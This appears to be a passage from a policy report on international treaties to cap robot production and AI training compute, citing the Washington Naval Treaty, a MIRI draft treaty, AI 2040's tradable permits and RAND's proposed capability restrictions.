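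These precedents show that rivals can verify limits on dangerous technology, but a country would lose far more economically by giving up robots than by giving up nuclear or chemical weapons. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which MIRI also cites, is a closer comparison because it limited production that countries wanted to continue. It stopped a race to build battleships, but navies turned to building cruisers, which it limited only in size, and Japan later withdrew. A limit on humanoids could similarly lead manufacturers to build wheeled robots with the same arms and software.

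A limit on robot growth is more stable if countries can detect cheating quickly. Suppose countries agree to limit robot growth to 30% a year and one secretly grows by 100%. It gains an advantage of 4% after a month, 24% after six months and 137% after two years. Large factories and power stations are hard to hide from satellites, so inspectors might well notice in time. It would be harder to prove that a new plant was for robots rather than cars, and to agree on a response before the advantage grew.

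Countries might also restrain themselves for fear of being left behind in a later split. Forethought imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who might end up in the losing group has a reason to oppose the first split. That reason is strongest before people know who will lead. This fits the view in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that power-sharing agreements are feasible only if countries work on them before AI progress speeds up.

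### What would the proposed agreements limit?

MIRI's draft would ban AI training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations and require monitoring of those above 10^22. Countries would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000, to a monitored site. The draft restricts research that could lead to superintelligence, but expressly permits industrial automation and sets no limit on robots or factories. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) also proposes a ban on AI systems above a computing threshold.

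Such limits could still slow robot growth indirectly. A ban on training better AI systems might delay the boom for years if today's AI can't control robots well enough to replace people, but the treaty would have much less effect if capable systems already existed. By Binder's estimate, a cluster of 16 H100 chips could run about 60 robots, so inspectors could estimate how many robots a large data centre could control. But robots with onboard computers would fall outside the rule, however many a factory made.

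The main exception is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, in which the United States and China cap both robots and computing with tradable permits. Rodriguez and Cox report that the project gives the plan, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. They add that about 99% of the computing relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare, and that equipment to verify how the computing is used would add only 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. Robots would be spread across factories, farms and building sites, so a cap on them would need a different kind of inspection. Precision gears might be the best thing to track, because a few companies make most strain-wave gears, but robot makers could switch to designs that use fewer of them.

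Governments could also restrict what robots can do rather than how many robots companies make. RAND suggests banning combinations of capabilities that pose excessive risks, requiring minimum levels of security and encouraging makers to build specialised robots. But it finds that few, if any, comprehensive restrictions on such combinations could be imposed without jeopardising a country's economic competitiveness. A government acting alone would therefore face the same problem Binder describes, even if it only wanted its robots to be safer.
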